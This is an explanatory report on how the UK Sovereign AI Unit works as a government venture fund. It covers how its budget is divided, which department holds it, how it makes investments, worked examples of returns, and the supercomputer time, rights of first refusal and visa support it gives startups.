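# How the UK Sovereign AI Unit is designed as a venture fund inside government

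## What the Sovereign AI Unit is and how its money is divided

The Sovereign AI Unit is a body inside the UK government that buys shares in young British artificial intelligence companies. It also gives AI companies free time on public supercomputers, pays visa costs for researchers they hire from abroad, makes grants and offers government contracts. The government launched the unit on 16 April 2026 with £500 million. The government's press release for the launch, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, described the unit as "acting like a venture capital fund with the muscle of the state behind it". A venture capital fund buys shares in many young companies, expects most of them to return little or nothing, and relies on a few large successes to pay for the rest.

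Official pages use "Sovereign AI Unit", "Sovereign AI Fund" and "Sovereign AI" more or less interchangeably. Strictly, the fund is only the part that buys shares, while the unit is the whole operation, including the supercomputer time, visas, contracts and grants. On launch day the fund announced one share purchase, in Callosum, a London company whose software makes different kinds of computer chip work together. Six other startups received supercomputer time instead.

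### How startups raise money

A startup usually spends money for years before it earns much. It covers the gap by selling new shares to investors in a series of funding rounds. A pre-seed round pays founders to turn an idea into a prototype. A seed round pays for a first product and a search for customers. By Series A the company can normally show that people want what it makes, and it raises money to hire and sell. Series B and Series C rounds pay for expansion and tend to be larger. These names are customary and have no legal definition, and an AI company with heavy computing bills may raise far more at seed than a software company raises at Series A. In early December 2026, Sovereign AI's home page gave its range as "Pre-Seed to Growth", with cheques of £1 million to £10 million.

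A share is a slice of ownership. Suppose a founder and an investor agree that a company is worth £8 million, and the investor then pays £2 million for new shares. The company is now worth £10 million including the cash, so the investor owns 2/10, or 20%. If the company later issues new shares that give someone else a fifth of the company, the first investor's stake shrinks to 20% × 0.8 = 16%, which investors call dilution. If a buyer then pays £200 million for the company, the first investor receives £32 million, sixteen times the original investment. If the company fails instead, the investor will probably get nothing. Real deals add terms such as voting rights, board seats and the right to be paid before other shareholders.

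With a grant, the government would give the company the same £2 million for a stated purpose, such as building a dataset, and the founders would keep all their shares. The government could require the company to spend the money on the dataset, but it would normally get none of it back, whether the company collapsed or sold for £200 million. With a contract, the government would pay for a product or a piece of work that it wanted for itself. The unit does all of these things under one name, which makes its budget hard to read.

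### From the action plan to the launch

The unit began as a recommendation in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 proposals by the technology investor Matt Clifford that the government published in January 2025. The last proposal called for a new body, "UK Sovereign AI", to work with private companies and increase Britain's stake in advanced AI. Funding followed in mid-2025. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, described a package of about £2 billion over four years, much of it for carrying out the plan. About £1 billion was for public computing capacity and up to £500 million was for the new unit.

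The unit was spending before that budget opened. In September, the junior technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer to Parliament, *Sovereign AI Unit* (2025), that the funding would become available the following April, but that the unit had already put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium working to speed up drug discovery. Narayan also expected the unit to invest through the British Business Bank, the government-owned bank that finances smaller companies. By December, the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall (2025), had told a House of Commons committee that the unit was supporting Encode, a £5 million fellowship for AI scientists. Kendall had also chosen James Wise, a venture capitalist at the London firm Balderton Capital, as the unit's chair.

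In January 2026 the minister L Leong restated the unit's purpose in a letter to Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords. The letter, *L Leong to B Kidron re AI Debate*, is dated 19 January 2025, evidently in error, since Leong wrote in it that the government had set up the unit a year earlier. Leong described the unit's mission as building Britain's ability to "access, influence and, where necessary, control" critical AI. This aim is broader than helping startups grow, and it leaves open whether ownership, a contract or a supply of chips would best achieve it. By March the emphasis was on ownership. Narayan (2026) told Parliament that Sovereign AI was "a new government VC fund" and that buying shares directly would be central to it.

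The legal route for those purchases had also changed. In May 2026, Narayan said in another answer, *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), that the fund would buy shares through British Technology Investments Ltd (BTI), a company already owned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the unit's parent department. The British Business Bank has remained a partner in some deals.

### What the £500 million pays for

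No official source gives a full breakdown of the £500 million. The available figures come from different months, and some are already counted within larger ones.

The biggest part is £282 million, which the UK government described in the launch release as Sovereign AI's offer to support startups with research and development. It includes the unit's first call for grant applications, for "strategic assets", meaning datasets and automated laboratories that many companies could use. The first round had £9 million, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*. A larger programme was to follow, subject to approvals, with total spending "over the four-year period rising to up to £160 million". That total would include the £9 million, but elsewhere on the same page the fund described the later programme alone as worth up to £160 million, which would make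 the £9 million additional.

On 31 August 2026 the Treasury and the Cabinet Office opened the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, under which public bodies pay startups to develop AI for uses such as hospital administration. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) gives the scheme's size as £100 million. Since this is also money for research and development, it probably belongs to the £282 million as well. Strategic assets and procurement together would then take up to £260 million, leaving £22 million for other things. If the £9 million round is separate, then that round, the £8 million for OpenBind and the £5 million for Encode add up to exactly £22 million. This may be a coincidence, particularly as the unit made the OpenBind investment before its main budget opened.

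The procurement scheme is easy to confuse with a separate commitment of up to £100 million to buy British AI chips once they reach a set standard of performance. Kendall listed that commitment in the December 2025 letter as part of a wider package for the AI sector, alongside £250 million for computing capacity. Ministers have not mentioned either sum when describing the unit's own £500 million.

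The amount left for buying shares depends on whether the £282 million is part of the £500 million or separate from it. If it is part of the £500 million, at most £218 million remains, less any salaries, visa costs and legal fees the unit pays from the same budget. If it is separate, the fund could in principle spend the whole £500 million on shares.

The evidence better supports the smaller figure. In June 2026, a further answer from Narayan, *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), described the fund as having around £500 million and combining share purchases with research funding, procurement and access to public computing. The launch release also linked the £500 million to the whole national effort. Neither statement is an account of spending, and "combining" could mean only that the activities share a brand. Still, both statements fit a single budget covering everything better than two separate ones.

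Other statements suggest that the whole £500 million is for investment. In its essay *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), Sovereign AI called itself "a £500m fund". *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the law firm Travers Smith, accepts that description and refers to £500 million "spread across early-stage investments". Wise had written in February that the unit was "not a grant-making institution", which Computer Weekly quoted at the launch. If the £282 million is inside the budget, however, 56% of the money at launch was for research support, mostly grants and contracts, and the venture fund was the smaller part of the unit.

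Supercomputer time seems to come on top of the unit's £500 million. It comes from the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's group of publicly funded AI supercomputers, and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* named DSIT as AIRR's funder. The 2025 package included a separate line of about £1 billion for computing, and a separate UK government policy paper promised the unit dedicated access. The unit expected to hand out computing time worth tens of millions of pounds in its first year. If AIRR's budget covers the cost, as seems likely, the unit's support is worth more than its £500 million.

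The 2025 package covered four years, the grants page also refers to a four-year period, and the unit's funding opened in April 2026. This suggests that the four years run from April 2026 to March 2030. Spread evenly, the £218 million would come to about £55 million a year, but venture funds rarely spend evenly because they hold money back for second investments in the companies that do well.

### Which department holds the money and the shares

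On 22 July 2026, three months after the unit's launch, the government of the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced that it would break up DSIT, the unit's parent department, and share out its work. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). Its new responsibilities included supporting innovative firms from early research through to expansion, with closer links to the British Business Bank. The fact sheet did not mention the Sovereign AI Unit, which could have fitted either department's remit.

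Saskia Koopman of the newspaper City AM reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) that a ministerial letter in September gave DBIST responsibility for AI growth, investment and infrastructure. The Sovereign AI Unit buys shares in AI companies, so it fits most naturally there. But ministers also admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department. Narayan, by then AI minister, was to serve in both DBIST and the Prime Minister's office.

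The departments' actions since then are consistent with a split. DBIST answered a freedom of information request about the fund, which suggests that it holds the records. It also leads one of the procurement scheme's first four competitions, on making computing more efficient. But the Cabinet Office has announced recent share purchases, including those in the chip designer Fractile (*Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026) and the defence company Agon (*Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*, 2026). A press release is weak evidence of which department pays, because the department whose minister is speaking often publishes it.

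If the fund has followed the route that Narayan described in May, BTI legally owns the shares, and moving officials between departments does not change that. But a different minister may now control BTI. The most likely arrangement is that DBIST now holds both BTI and the unit's budget while the Cabinet Office directs strategy, but no official source confirms this.

### The October 2026 increase

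The new government kept the unit and gave it more money. On 24 October 2026, four days before HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £60 million for the fund. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) tied the money to the fund's "ability to invest directly in promising UK AI companies". The money is therefore for buying shares, and it is the only sum the government has publicly earmarked for that so far. The same package gave the AI Security Institute £120 million.

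The £60 million also lets the fund enter a new field. By early December Sovereign AI had added "Physical & Industrial AI" to its home page as a sixth priority. It covers robots, autonomous systems and the use of AI models in manufacturing, energy and logistics.

The published totals do not quite add up after this. The home page gave the fund's size as "£600M+", but £500 million plus £60 million is £560 million. The contracts may explain part of the gap. In September Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page offered up to £100 million over the life of the scheme, and by 6 December it offered up to £180 million. If the extra £80 million is new money, the total is £640 million, which would fit the home page. If it came out of money meant for shares, the fund has less to invest than before the Budget.

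| Assumption | Most available for shares at launch | Most available for shares in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The £282m is inside the £500m, and the extra £80m for contracts is new money | £218m | £278m |
| The £282m is inside the £500m, and the extra £80m comes out of the money for shares | £218m | £198m |
| The £282m is on top of the £500m, and so is the extra £80m | £500m | £560m |

The top row is the most plausible because it agrees with the June answer to Parliament and with a total above £600 million. BTI's annual accounts should eventually narrow the range, since they will show how much the government has put into the company and what it has paid for shares.

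## The government's case for buying shares on market terms

Ministers put part of the £500 million into shares, rather than spending it all on grants and contracts, because they think Britain is good at starting AI companies but bad at keeping them as they grow. In its May essay, Sovereign AI named DeepMind and Arm as British successes, but complained that companies "too often" had to raise money abroad. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Two years later the Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm, the Cambridge company whose chip designs are used in most of the world's smartphones. When the Cabinet Office announced the investment in Fractile in November 2026, it repeated the complaint that other countries collect "the industrial and commercial rewards" of British breakthroughs.

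There is some evidence for this. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) reports that fewer than half of Britain's top AI academics stay in the country, and that many founders leave for the United States once their companies reach a certain size. A general shortage of money is harder to show, because British AI startups raised £6 billion of venture capital in 2025 and more than £3 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to UKTN's *UK government to launch £500m sovereign AI fund* (2026). Those totals do not separate British investors from foreign ones, so much of the money may have come from abroad, as the government's argument implies.

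A bigger difficulty for the government is that the fund mostly buys shares early, while companies tend to look abroad when they need very large sums, often years after their first rounds. Travers Smith saw a shortage of funding in Britain at the growth stage but no lack of seed money. A peer made a similar point in the House of Lords on 1 June 2026, in the exchange *Sovereign AI Fund*. The minister agreed and pointed to other policies that might keep companies in Britain, such as public supercomputers and government purchasing.

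At the launch, James Wise, the unit's chair, said the fund would introduce founders raising larger rounds to "the best investors in the world" and that they would have "a hotline to the British Business Bank", according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"*. The early investment is therefore partly a way to build a relationship with founders before those larger rounds, though it does not provide the money for them.

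### A public share of the gains

If the government buys shares in a company instead of giving it a grant, the government can profit if the company becomes more valuable. Narayan told Parliament in March that direct investment would give Britain "a stake in the technologies shaping our future" and would protect people from "future economic shocks", but did not explain how it would protect them. Presumably, if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of AI companies, a government that owns shares will receive some of that income and can spend it on the people who lose out.

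Travers Smith saw the influence of the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* that governments should help finance young companies through the risky years before private investors arrive. Under this model, the government keeps its shares when those investors come in, so the public profits from any later success. Boardwave (2026), a network for technology executives, described the taxpayer as "effectively the limited partner". In a private venture fund, the limited partners are the pension funds and other backers who supply the money and let professional managers choose the companies.

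Michael Gaffney, a spokesperson for Sovereign AI, told EMEA Finance in July that the unit wanted to create a return for the Exchequer, "and it will". His reasons were that the AI sector had grown 23 times faster than the economy in the previous year and that wider use of AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion to national output. Neither figure is strong evidence that the fund's shares will make money. A fast-growing sector can be a poor investment if share prices already reflect the growth, and much of the benefit of using AI goes to the businesses that use it rather than to their suppliers' shareholders.

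The government will also judge the fund on more than profit. Narayan told Parliament in May that it would assess value for money by looking at growing strategically important companies and anchoring them in Britain, attracting private capital and strengthening the wider AI sector. Narayan gave no target rate of return. The fund could therefore count as a success even if it made a modest loss, and a large profit might not prevent it from counting as a failure if its companies moved to California.

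"Market terms" are the price and rights that a private investor would accept for the same shares. Sovereign AI promises founders on its home page that it will match the terms of any serious venture capitalist. If the fund paid more than the market price, it would be giving taxpayers' money to the existing owners. If it asked for a lower price or unusual powers over the company, the strongest founders would probably go to another investor. Paying the market price also matters under subsidy law. The usual check is whether private investors buy shares in the same round on the same terms, and the fund says it invests alongside them.

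The government also hopes that its backing will attract other investors. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) says the unit wanted "to send a signal" that the government was backing a startup and that public-sector customers were waiting. As evidence, it cites a programme at Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, in which £100 million of public grants preceded more than £1.25 billion of private investment. Some of that investment might have come anyway. If the grants did attract investors by acting as a signal, the government can send one without owning shares.

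### The "sovereign edge"

The government has repeatedly denied that "sovereign" means Britain intends to make all its own AI, from chips to chatbots. In the May essay, Sovereign AI rejected a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry in favour of a "sovereign edge", meaning a few fields in which British companies could become indispensable to everyone else. Wise told Anglofuturism, in *This is how Britain wins*, that doing everything at home "would make Bletchley Park look like a weekend crossword", referring to Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War.

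The underlying idea is leverage. A country that buys most of its AI from abroad is in a weak position if its suppliers raise prices or cut it off, but a stronger one if those suppliers also need something only it can provide. Wise's example was Arm, which licenses its designs to other chip companies. The example is awkward because SoftBank still controls Arm, and a British government has no obvious way to use Arm's position in a dispute. The leverage depends on who controls the company as well as where its engineers work.

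Some peers wanted a more ambitious policy. In the Lords exchange, one said that France, Germany, South Korea, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Ukraine were investing in their own AI models, and asked whether the fund would pay for a British one. The minister replied that the fund was concentrating on areas where Britain "can realistically develop a comparative advantage", and that it was not meant to replace foreign cloud providers.

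The table below lists the fund's five original priority fields and the recent addition, physical and industrial AI. The descriptions come from Sovereign AI's *Request for Founders* and its home page, which both advertise the fund to founders, so the last column is the unit's sales pitch rather than an independent assessment.

| Field | Companies the fund wants | Why the unit thinks Britain can compete |
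|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | New kinds of chip, including chips that compute with light, and software that gets more work out of existing ones | Chip design and computer systems research |
| Foundation models (large models that other products build on) | New designs and training methods, especially ones that need less computing power | Many machine-learning researchers, and founders leaving the leading laboratories |
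| Health and life sciences | Drug design, clinically tested diagnostics, and tools that fit into the NHS's daily work | Health data on a whole population, linked clinical trial networks and an established route to approval |
| Scientific discovery | Design of materials and proteins, simulation, and automated laboratories | A dense cluster of universities and national laboratories |
| Trust, safety and assurance | Tools to test, monitor and audit AI systems | The AI Security Institute, and regulated industries that make demanding first customers |
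| Physical and industrial AI | Robots, autonomous systems, and models for factories, energy and logistics | Engineering, manufacturing and robotics research |

These fields are broad enough that a startup doing serious AI research could probably fit at least one of them, and the unit also works with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund on defence companies. The list excludes some businesses, such as a general cloud provider that would compete with Amazon. Beyond that, the fund narrows its focus mainly through the companies it chooses.

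### How the fund makes an investment

A founder who wants the fund to buy shares can start with the contact form on Sovereign AI's website. The unit runs formal competitions, with published guidance and closing dates, for grants and contracts but not for equity. Its staff also look for companies themselves. Sovereign AI's job advertisement *Managing Partner* made the head of the fund responsible for leading the "sourcing, evaluation and execution of deals" and described the intended companies as UK-based startups and scaleups. A company with a foreign parent can reorganise itself under a British one, in what investors call a "flip". The Technology Secretary promised at the launch that the unit would pay the legal fees (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*).

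In November 2026 the website listed only three people on the investment team besides Wise: the managing partner, Suzanne Ashman; the investment partner, Joséphine Kant; and an investor, Will Bushby. Ashman is also a venture capitalist, and Kant used to work at Y Combinator, the American startup programme. Gaffney told EMEA Finance that the team judges a company on its technical merit, its commercial potential and its relevance to British priorities. Wise had said at the launch that a company must have the potential to be "a huge commercial success". A business that mattered to national security but would only ever make small profits would therefore be a better candidate for a contract than for investment.

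Before buying shares, the team carries out due diligence, which normally means checking a company's technology, finances, ownership and legal risks. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* states that the unit expects companies to obey all applicable laws, including British copyright law. A member of the House of Lords asked the government to go further and refuse money to any company that trained AI on copyrighted work without a licence, even overseas. The minister restated the expectation about British law but did not promise to refuse money to such companies.

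Tech.eu reported that the fund both leads and follows funding rounds, usually at seed and Series A. The lead investor negotiates the price and main terms, and the followers decide whether to accept them. When the fund follows, a private investor with their own money at stake has set the price, which is good evidence that the fund is buying on market terms. The evidence is weaker when the fund leads, because its own staff have negotiated the price and other investors may be reassured by the government's involvement.

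The decision then goes to an investment committee chaired by the managing partner. In May 2026 Narayan said that the committee has "delegated authority" from the board of British Technology Investments Ltd, the government company that buys the shares. The committee can therefore commit money up to a set limit, which Narayan did not give, without asking the board each time. It takes the "vast majority" of decisions, according to Narayan's other answer that day, and the board may decide exceptional cases. Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk and answer to Parliament for the results, but they do not choose the companies. The committee reports every month to the company's board and to a separate strategy board.

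Delegation makes "market speed" possible. In the launch speech, Kendall complained of government decisions "being shunted between too many departments" and cited the eight years it took to produce the Online Safety Act. A law is a poor comparison for an investment, but speed does matter in venture capital. A popular startup may fill its funding round within days or weeks. An investor that needs six months will miss the round and will tend to see companies that faster investors have already turned down, so a slow public fund could end up with a poor portfolio even if it paid market prices.

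Wise illustrated the fund's pace with the example of a company it had dealt with the week before the launch. According to Tech.eu, the team met the founders on Monday, did due diligence on Tuesday, decided on Wednesday and took the founders out to celebrate on Thursday. This is only one case, and Wise, who chairs the fund, was speaking at a party for it. The example also ends with a decision, after which lawyers usually need more time to draw up the contracts and complete the purchase. One day of due diligence is very short unless the team already knew the company or relied on another investor's work.

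The fund makes decisions quickly but has not made many deals. Kendall said at the launch that it had already made two investments, and three months later EMEA Finance counted three.

### The maximum cheque

The fund halved its maximum investment within a month of launching. On 17 April 2026, Sovereign AI's *Building Britain's AI Future* offered startups "between £1m and £20m". By 14 May the range was £1 million to £10 million, according to Lewis Silkin's *New sovereign venture fund offers immigration benefits for international AI talent* (2026), and it was the same in early December.

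According to launch coverage by the news site 150sec, the official website then listed up to £20 million in shares and, on top of that, awards and contracts of up to £10 million. The limit on awards and contracts is still £10 million, so the fund must have cut the limit on shares.

The cut may have changed little in practice. When the fund launched, Wise said in an interview quoted by 150sec that it would invest "between £5 to £10 million. Sometimes a bit more, sometimes a bit less". In July the fund called £1 million to £10 million its "typical" range, which allows for exceptions.

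Wise also expected to invest directly in 40 to 50 companies. That would cost £200 million to £250 million at £5 million each, close to the £218 million that was probably available for shares at launch. At £10 million each, it would cost £400 million to £500 million. With £218 million, Wise's number is therefore realistic only if the average investment is near £5 million and the fund keeps almost nothing back for second investments. Boardwave gave a lower figure of roughly 25 companies, which is what £500 million would buy at £20 million each. By July the fund was declining to give a target.

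### What a stake might be worth

Suppose the fund pays £10 million for new shares in a round that values the company at £200 million, including the new money. The fund then owns 5%. The company later raises two more rounds, each of which dilutes existing shareholders by 20%. If the fund buys none of the new shares, its stake falls to 5% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%. If the company is then sold for £2 billion and all shares have equal rights, the fund receives £64 million, or 6.4 times what it paid.

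The fund could keep its 5% stake by investing again in both later rounds. If those rounds valued the company at £500 million and £1 billion, buying back the lost 1% each time would cost £5 million and then £10 million. The fund would have spent £25 million in all and would receive £100 million from the sale. Its profit would be £75 million instead of £54 million, but it would have £15 million less to invest in other companies.

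A sale at £2 billion is rare. A simple example shows how many the fund would need to cover its failures. The fund makes 20 investments of £10 million each, £200 million in total. Ten of the companies fail and return nothing. Each of the other ten returns either the original £10 million or £64 million, like the company above.

| Companies returning £64m | Companies returning £10m | Companies returning nothing | Total returned | Profit or loss |
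|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | £154m | −£46m |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | £208m | +£8m |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | £262m | +£62m |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | £316m | +£116m |

With one big success, the fund would lose almost a quarter of its money. It needs two to break even. Three would give a profit of 31%, but if the money took ten years to come back, that would be only about 2.7% a year before salaries and inflation. If a single company sold for £20 billion, a 3.2% stake would bring in £640 million, more than three times the cost of the whole portfolio.

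Venture investors worry less about failure than most public officials do, because a fund that picks safe companies to avoid embarrassing losses can easily do worse than one in which half the companies fail. In the same example, if the fund chose more cautiously and five of the ten failures instead returned the fund's investment, it would gain £50 million. If just one of the companies that only returned the fund's investment became a £64 million success, it would gain £54 million.

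The government's return depends as much on the price it pays for its shares as on the company's eventual size. The Fractile round valued the company at more than £5 billion, so £10 million there would have bought less than 0.2%. For that stake to be worth £64 million, Fractile would have to reach a value of more than £32 billion without issuing any more shares. Such an investment may serve the government's aim of having a British chip designer, but it is unlikely to earn enough to cover the losses on many failed investments.

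## What companies get besides money: supercomputer time, visas, contracts and grants

Many investors can write a £10 million cheque, so the unit competes for founders partly by offering things that private investors do not control. In its August 2026 essay, Sovereign AI told founders "We offer what no other VC can" and listed supercomputer time, visas, government contracts, and grants for datasets and laboratories. The claim is only partly true, because the government also gives companies supercomputer time through ordinary research calls, and many visa applicants can pay extra for a fast decision whoever employs them.

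### Supercomputer time

The unit gives startups free time on the graphics processing units (GPUs) of AIRR, the public supercomputer network. Most AI companies train their models on GPUs, which do thousands of calculations at once. AIRR's first two machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,400 GH200 chips, each of which joins a GPU to a conventional processor, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. In August, Sovereign AI put AIRR's total capacity at more than 5,500 GPUs.

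Each startup can receive up to one million GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour. That is enough to run about 114 GPUs continuously for a year, or all 5,500 for about 7.6 days.

Cloud companies rented out comparable chips for very roughly $2 to $4 an hour in early 2026, or about £1.50 to £3. At those prices the full allowance is worth £1.5 million to £3 million. Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026) described half the allowance as "worth millions of pounds", which implies at least £4 an hour. The higher figure may reflect the list prices of the largest cloud providers, or the advantage of having thousands of chips wired closely together. Either way, the full allowance is worth about as much as one of the fund's smaller investments, and the company issues no shares for it.

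The UK government expected to allocate at least £20 million of computing time in the first year. At £3 per GPU hour, that would be about 7 million hours, or roughly a seventh of what 5,500 GPUs can supply in a year. AIRR's own budget probably covers the cost, but *Liz Kendall Urges UK Public to Embrace AI*, a newspaper report of the launch, counts the value of the access towards the unit's £500 million. Both could be right if the unit includes the computing time in its headline figure without paying for it in cash.

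### How the unit chose the first recipients

A startup began by sending the unit an expression of interest that described its project and how much computing it needed. If the unit invited it to continue, the company then went through checks with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, as 150sec reported. Applicants had to be doing substantial AI research and development in Britain. Sovereign AI judged them on four criteria:

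- how much the work matters to British capability
- whether the company has a realistic path to growing
- the technical quality and ambition of the research
- whether the project really needs a large amount of computing time.

The ordinary way to get time on Isambard-AI is to apply through an open call. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July, let companies and universities request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours, a higher maximum than the unit's. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and the organisers used a partly random draw to choose among those that scored well enough. The criteria concerned the research and did not include whether the applicant could become a large business. Small and medium-sized companies could submit a proposal to either this call or the unit's scheme, but not both.

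The open call also required companies to pay for part of their projects. For a small company developing a product close to the market, the computing time could make up at most 45% of the project's total cost. If the time was worth £900,000, the project had to cost at least £2 million and the company had to find the other £1.1 million. The limit comes from subsidy rules, which the call's guidance applies to every route into AIRR. The unit describes its own access as "fully funded", but this may mean only that the computing is free. A recipient may still have to show that it is spending its own money on the project.

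Smaller projects had other routes to supercomputer time. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* lists introductory grants of up to 10,000 GPU hours and a rapid scheme for smaller companies of up to 20,000. The unit's scheme gives a startup far more time than these routes, without a review by competing researchers.

The six companies that received supercomputer time at the launch work on quite different problems. The last column of the table shows which of them gave the fund a right of first refusal, meaning a right to be offered an investment before others. That column follows the list in Quantum Zeitgeist's *UK Launches £500M AI Fund, Backs First 7 Startups*, which matches the total of five Kendall gave in the launch speech.

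| Company | What it is building | Right of first refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Prima Mente | Models of DNA and gene activity, for research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's | Yes |
| Cosine | AI that writes software for defence and other regulated industries, and runs on the customer's own computers | Yes |
| Cursive | AI agents that keep learning while people use them | Yes |
| Doubleword | Software for running trained models cheaply and securely | Yes |
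| Odyssey | "World models" that learn from images and sound as well as text | Yes |
| Twig Bio | A model for designing microbes that make industrial ingredients | No |

The six companies received more than 3 million GPU hours between them, according to Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a blog post about the fund's announcement. The post is not a strong source, since it wrongly describes Callosum as a drug discovery company, but its total is consistent with another report. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Cosine received 500,000 hours, which would be about the average for the six.

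Cosine's plans give an idea of what a company can do with half the maximum allowance. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign UK industry coalition* says the company would start from a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which a model contains many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Cosine planned to enlarge the model, train it further and have it ready by late 2026. The model would handle long programming tasks and take in about 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Extending a working design takes much less computing than developing a large model from nothing, so a company can do a lot with 500,000 hours.

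The allocation should let Cosine train its model on a machine in Britain, and customers should then be able to run it without sending their data abroad. That may be enough for a defence contractor. Tech.eu reported that the allocation would allow a model with "no foreign dependency at any stage", but this is an exaggeration because the American company NVIDIA designs the chips in Isambard-AI.

### Closed applications and planned expansion

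At the launch, the government promised to assess applications on a rolling basis and said it was talking to about 30 more companies. By 9 September the unit had closed the round, although Sovereign AI's website still had a line inviting startups to apply. In early December the website described the "initial round" as closed, which suggests another may follow.

Companies had asked for far more supercomputer time than the unit could give. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications by June, for more than 67 million GPU hours. 5,500 GPUs running continuously provide about 48 million hours a year, and university researchers need many of those. The fund said it would double the time available to the startups it supported, but did not give the old or new total.

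DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set out a plan to spend over £1 billion on raising AIRR's computing power from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. The number of GPUs will probably grow less than twentyfold, because each newer chip does more calculations. DSIT expected annual spending to keep rising and to pass £300 million in 2029. Much of the extra capacity may therefore arrive near the end of the fund's first four years, too late for the companies it backed in 2026.

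Cloud computing could help sooner. In August, Sovereign AI said £250 million of cloud credits, which pay for time on privately run computers, would become available later in the year. At £1.50 to £3 an hour, they would buy 83 million to 167 million GPU hours, at least as much as the current AIRR machines can produce in 20 months. Sovereign AI did not say how much of this would go to its own startups, and its list of offers still did not include the credits on 6 December.

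### The right of first refusal

The rights of first refusal link free computing to the fund's share purchases. In the launch release, the government said the rights would create "a pathway from early support to follow-on funding" and ensure that the public "captures value" from national resources. The release included no price, maximum stake or expiry date for them.

A right of first refusal usually lets the holder match someone else's offer. If a startup agreed to sell £10 million of new shares to a venture capital firm at a £50 million valuation, it would first have to offer the same deal to the Sovereign AI Fund, which could buy the shares itself or let the firm go ahead. Tarre described Cosine's agreement differently, as an option to take part in the company's next funding round. Under that kind of agreement, the fund might buy £3 million of the shares and leave the other £7 million to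 the venture capital firm. The agreements may differ, and "right of first refusal" may be a loose name for some of them.

Under either version, the fund would probably pay the price that other investors had agreed. The free computing would not entitle it to a discount, and could even make the shares more expensive, in which case taxpayers would pay for the computing and then pay more for the shares as a result. Suppose a startup would have raised money at a valuation of £40 million, but uses its GPU hours to train an impressive model and raises at £60 million instead. If both valuations include the new money, £6 million would buy the fund 15% of the company at the lower valuation but only 10% at the higher one.

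The fund could have avoided this by asking for a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. With a warrant fixed at the £40 million valuation, the fund in the example would pay £6 million for shares worth about £9 million. The public would gain directly from the increase in value that its computers had helped to produce. Startups might have refused such a deal, though, particularly those with private investors willing to pay for computing on ordinary terms.

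The fund does gain a place in the round. Popular startups often turn investors away, and a contract could prevent that from happening to the fund. The fund also gets time to study the company. Sovereign AI carries out due diligence on every company that receives computing time, and can then see what the company achieves with it. If the company later raises money, much of the checking is already done. This may be one way to decide on an investment within days, as in Wise's example, without being careless.

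The right could also make it harder for a startup to raise money. A venture capital firm may spend weeks negotiating a deal and run up large legal fees, and will be less keen to do so if the government can then take all the shares. An option on only part of the round would do less damage. The effect on private investors therefore depends heavily on which version the companies signed. Publishing a standard contract would show this without revealing any company's finances.

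### Visas

At the launch, the government promised that each company the fund invests in would get visa decisions within one working day and could bring an initial ten researchers or engineers to Britain without paying for their visas.

Lewis Silkin, a law firm, described the promise of fast visa decisions as "effectively a super priority service", an option that the Home Office, the immigration department, already sells. The government did not create a new visa for AI workers. Someone on a Skilled Worker visa, the usual route for foreign engineers, still needs a graduate-level job and an employer licensed to sponsor them. Lewis Silkin gave the general minimum salary as £41,700 a year in May 2026, with a higher minimum for occupations whose going rate is above that.

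A decision within a day does not shorten the other steps. The employer may still need to get its licence, and the applicant has to gather documents and usually attend an appointment. A researcher applying for a Global Talent visa does not need a job offer but normally has to be endorsed by an approved body first. Lewis Silkin estimated that a new employee might be able to start "within weeks".

The fund has since set out how it pays the costs, in the Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Visa Reimbursement Scheme*. The company pays the fees itself and claims the money back after the employee has started work, so the visas are free only in the end. The job must be in research and development in Britain, which rules out a sales director or a finance chief. The scheme covers six types of visa:

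- Skilled Worker
- Scale-up Worker
- Global Talent
- Graduate
- High Potential Individual
- Innovator Founder.

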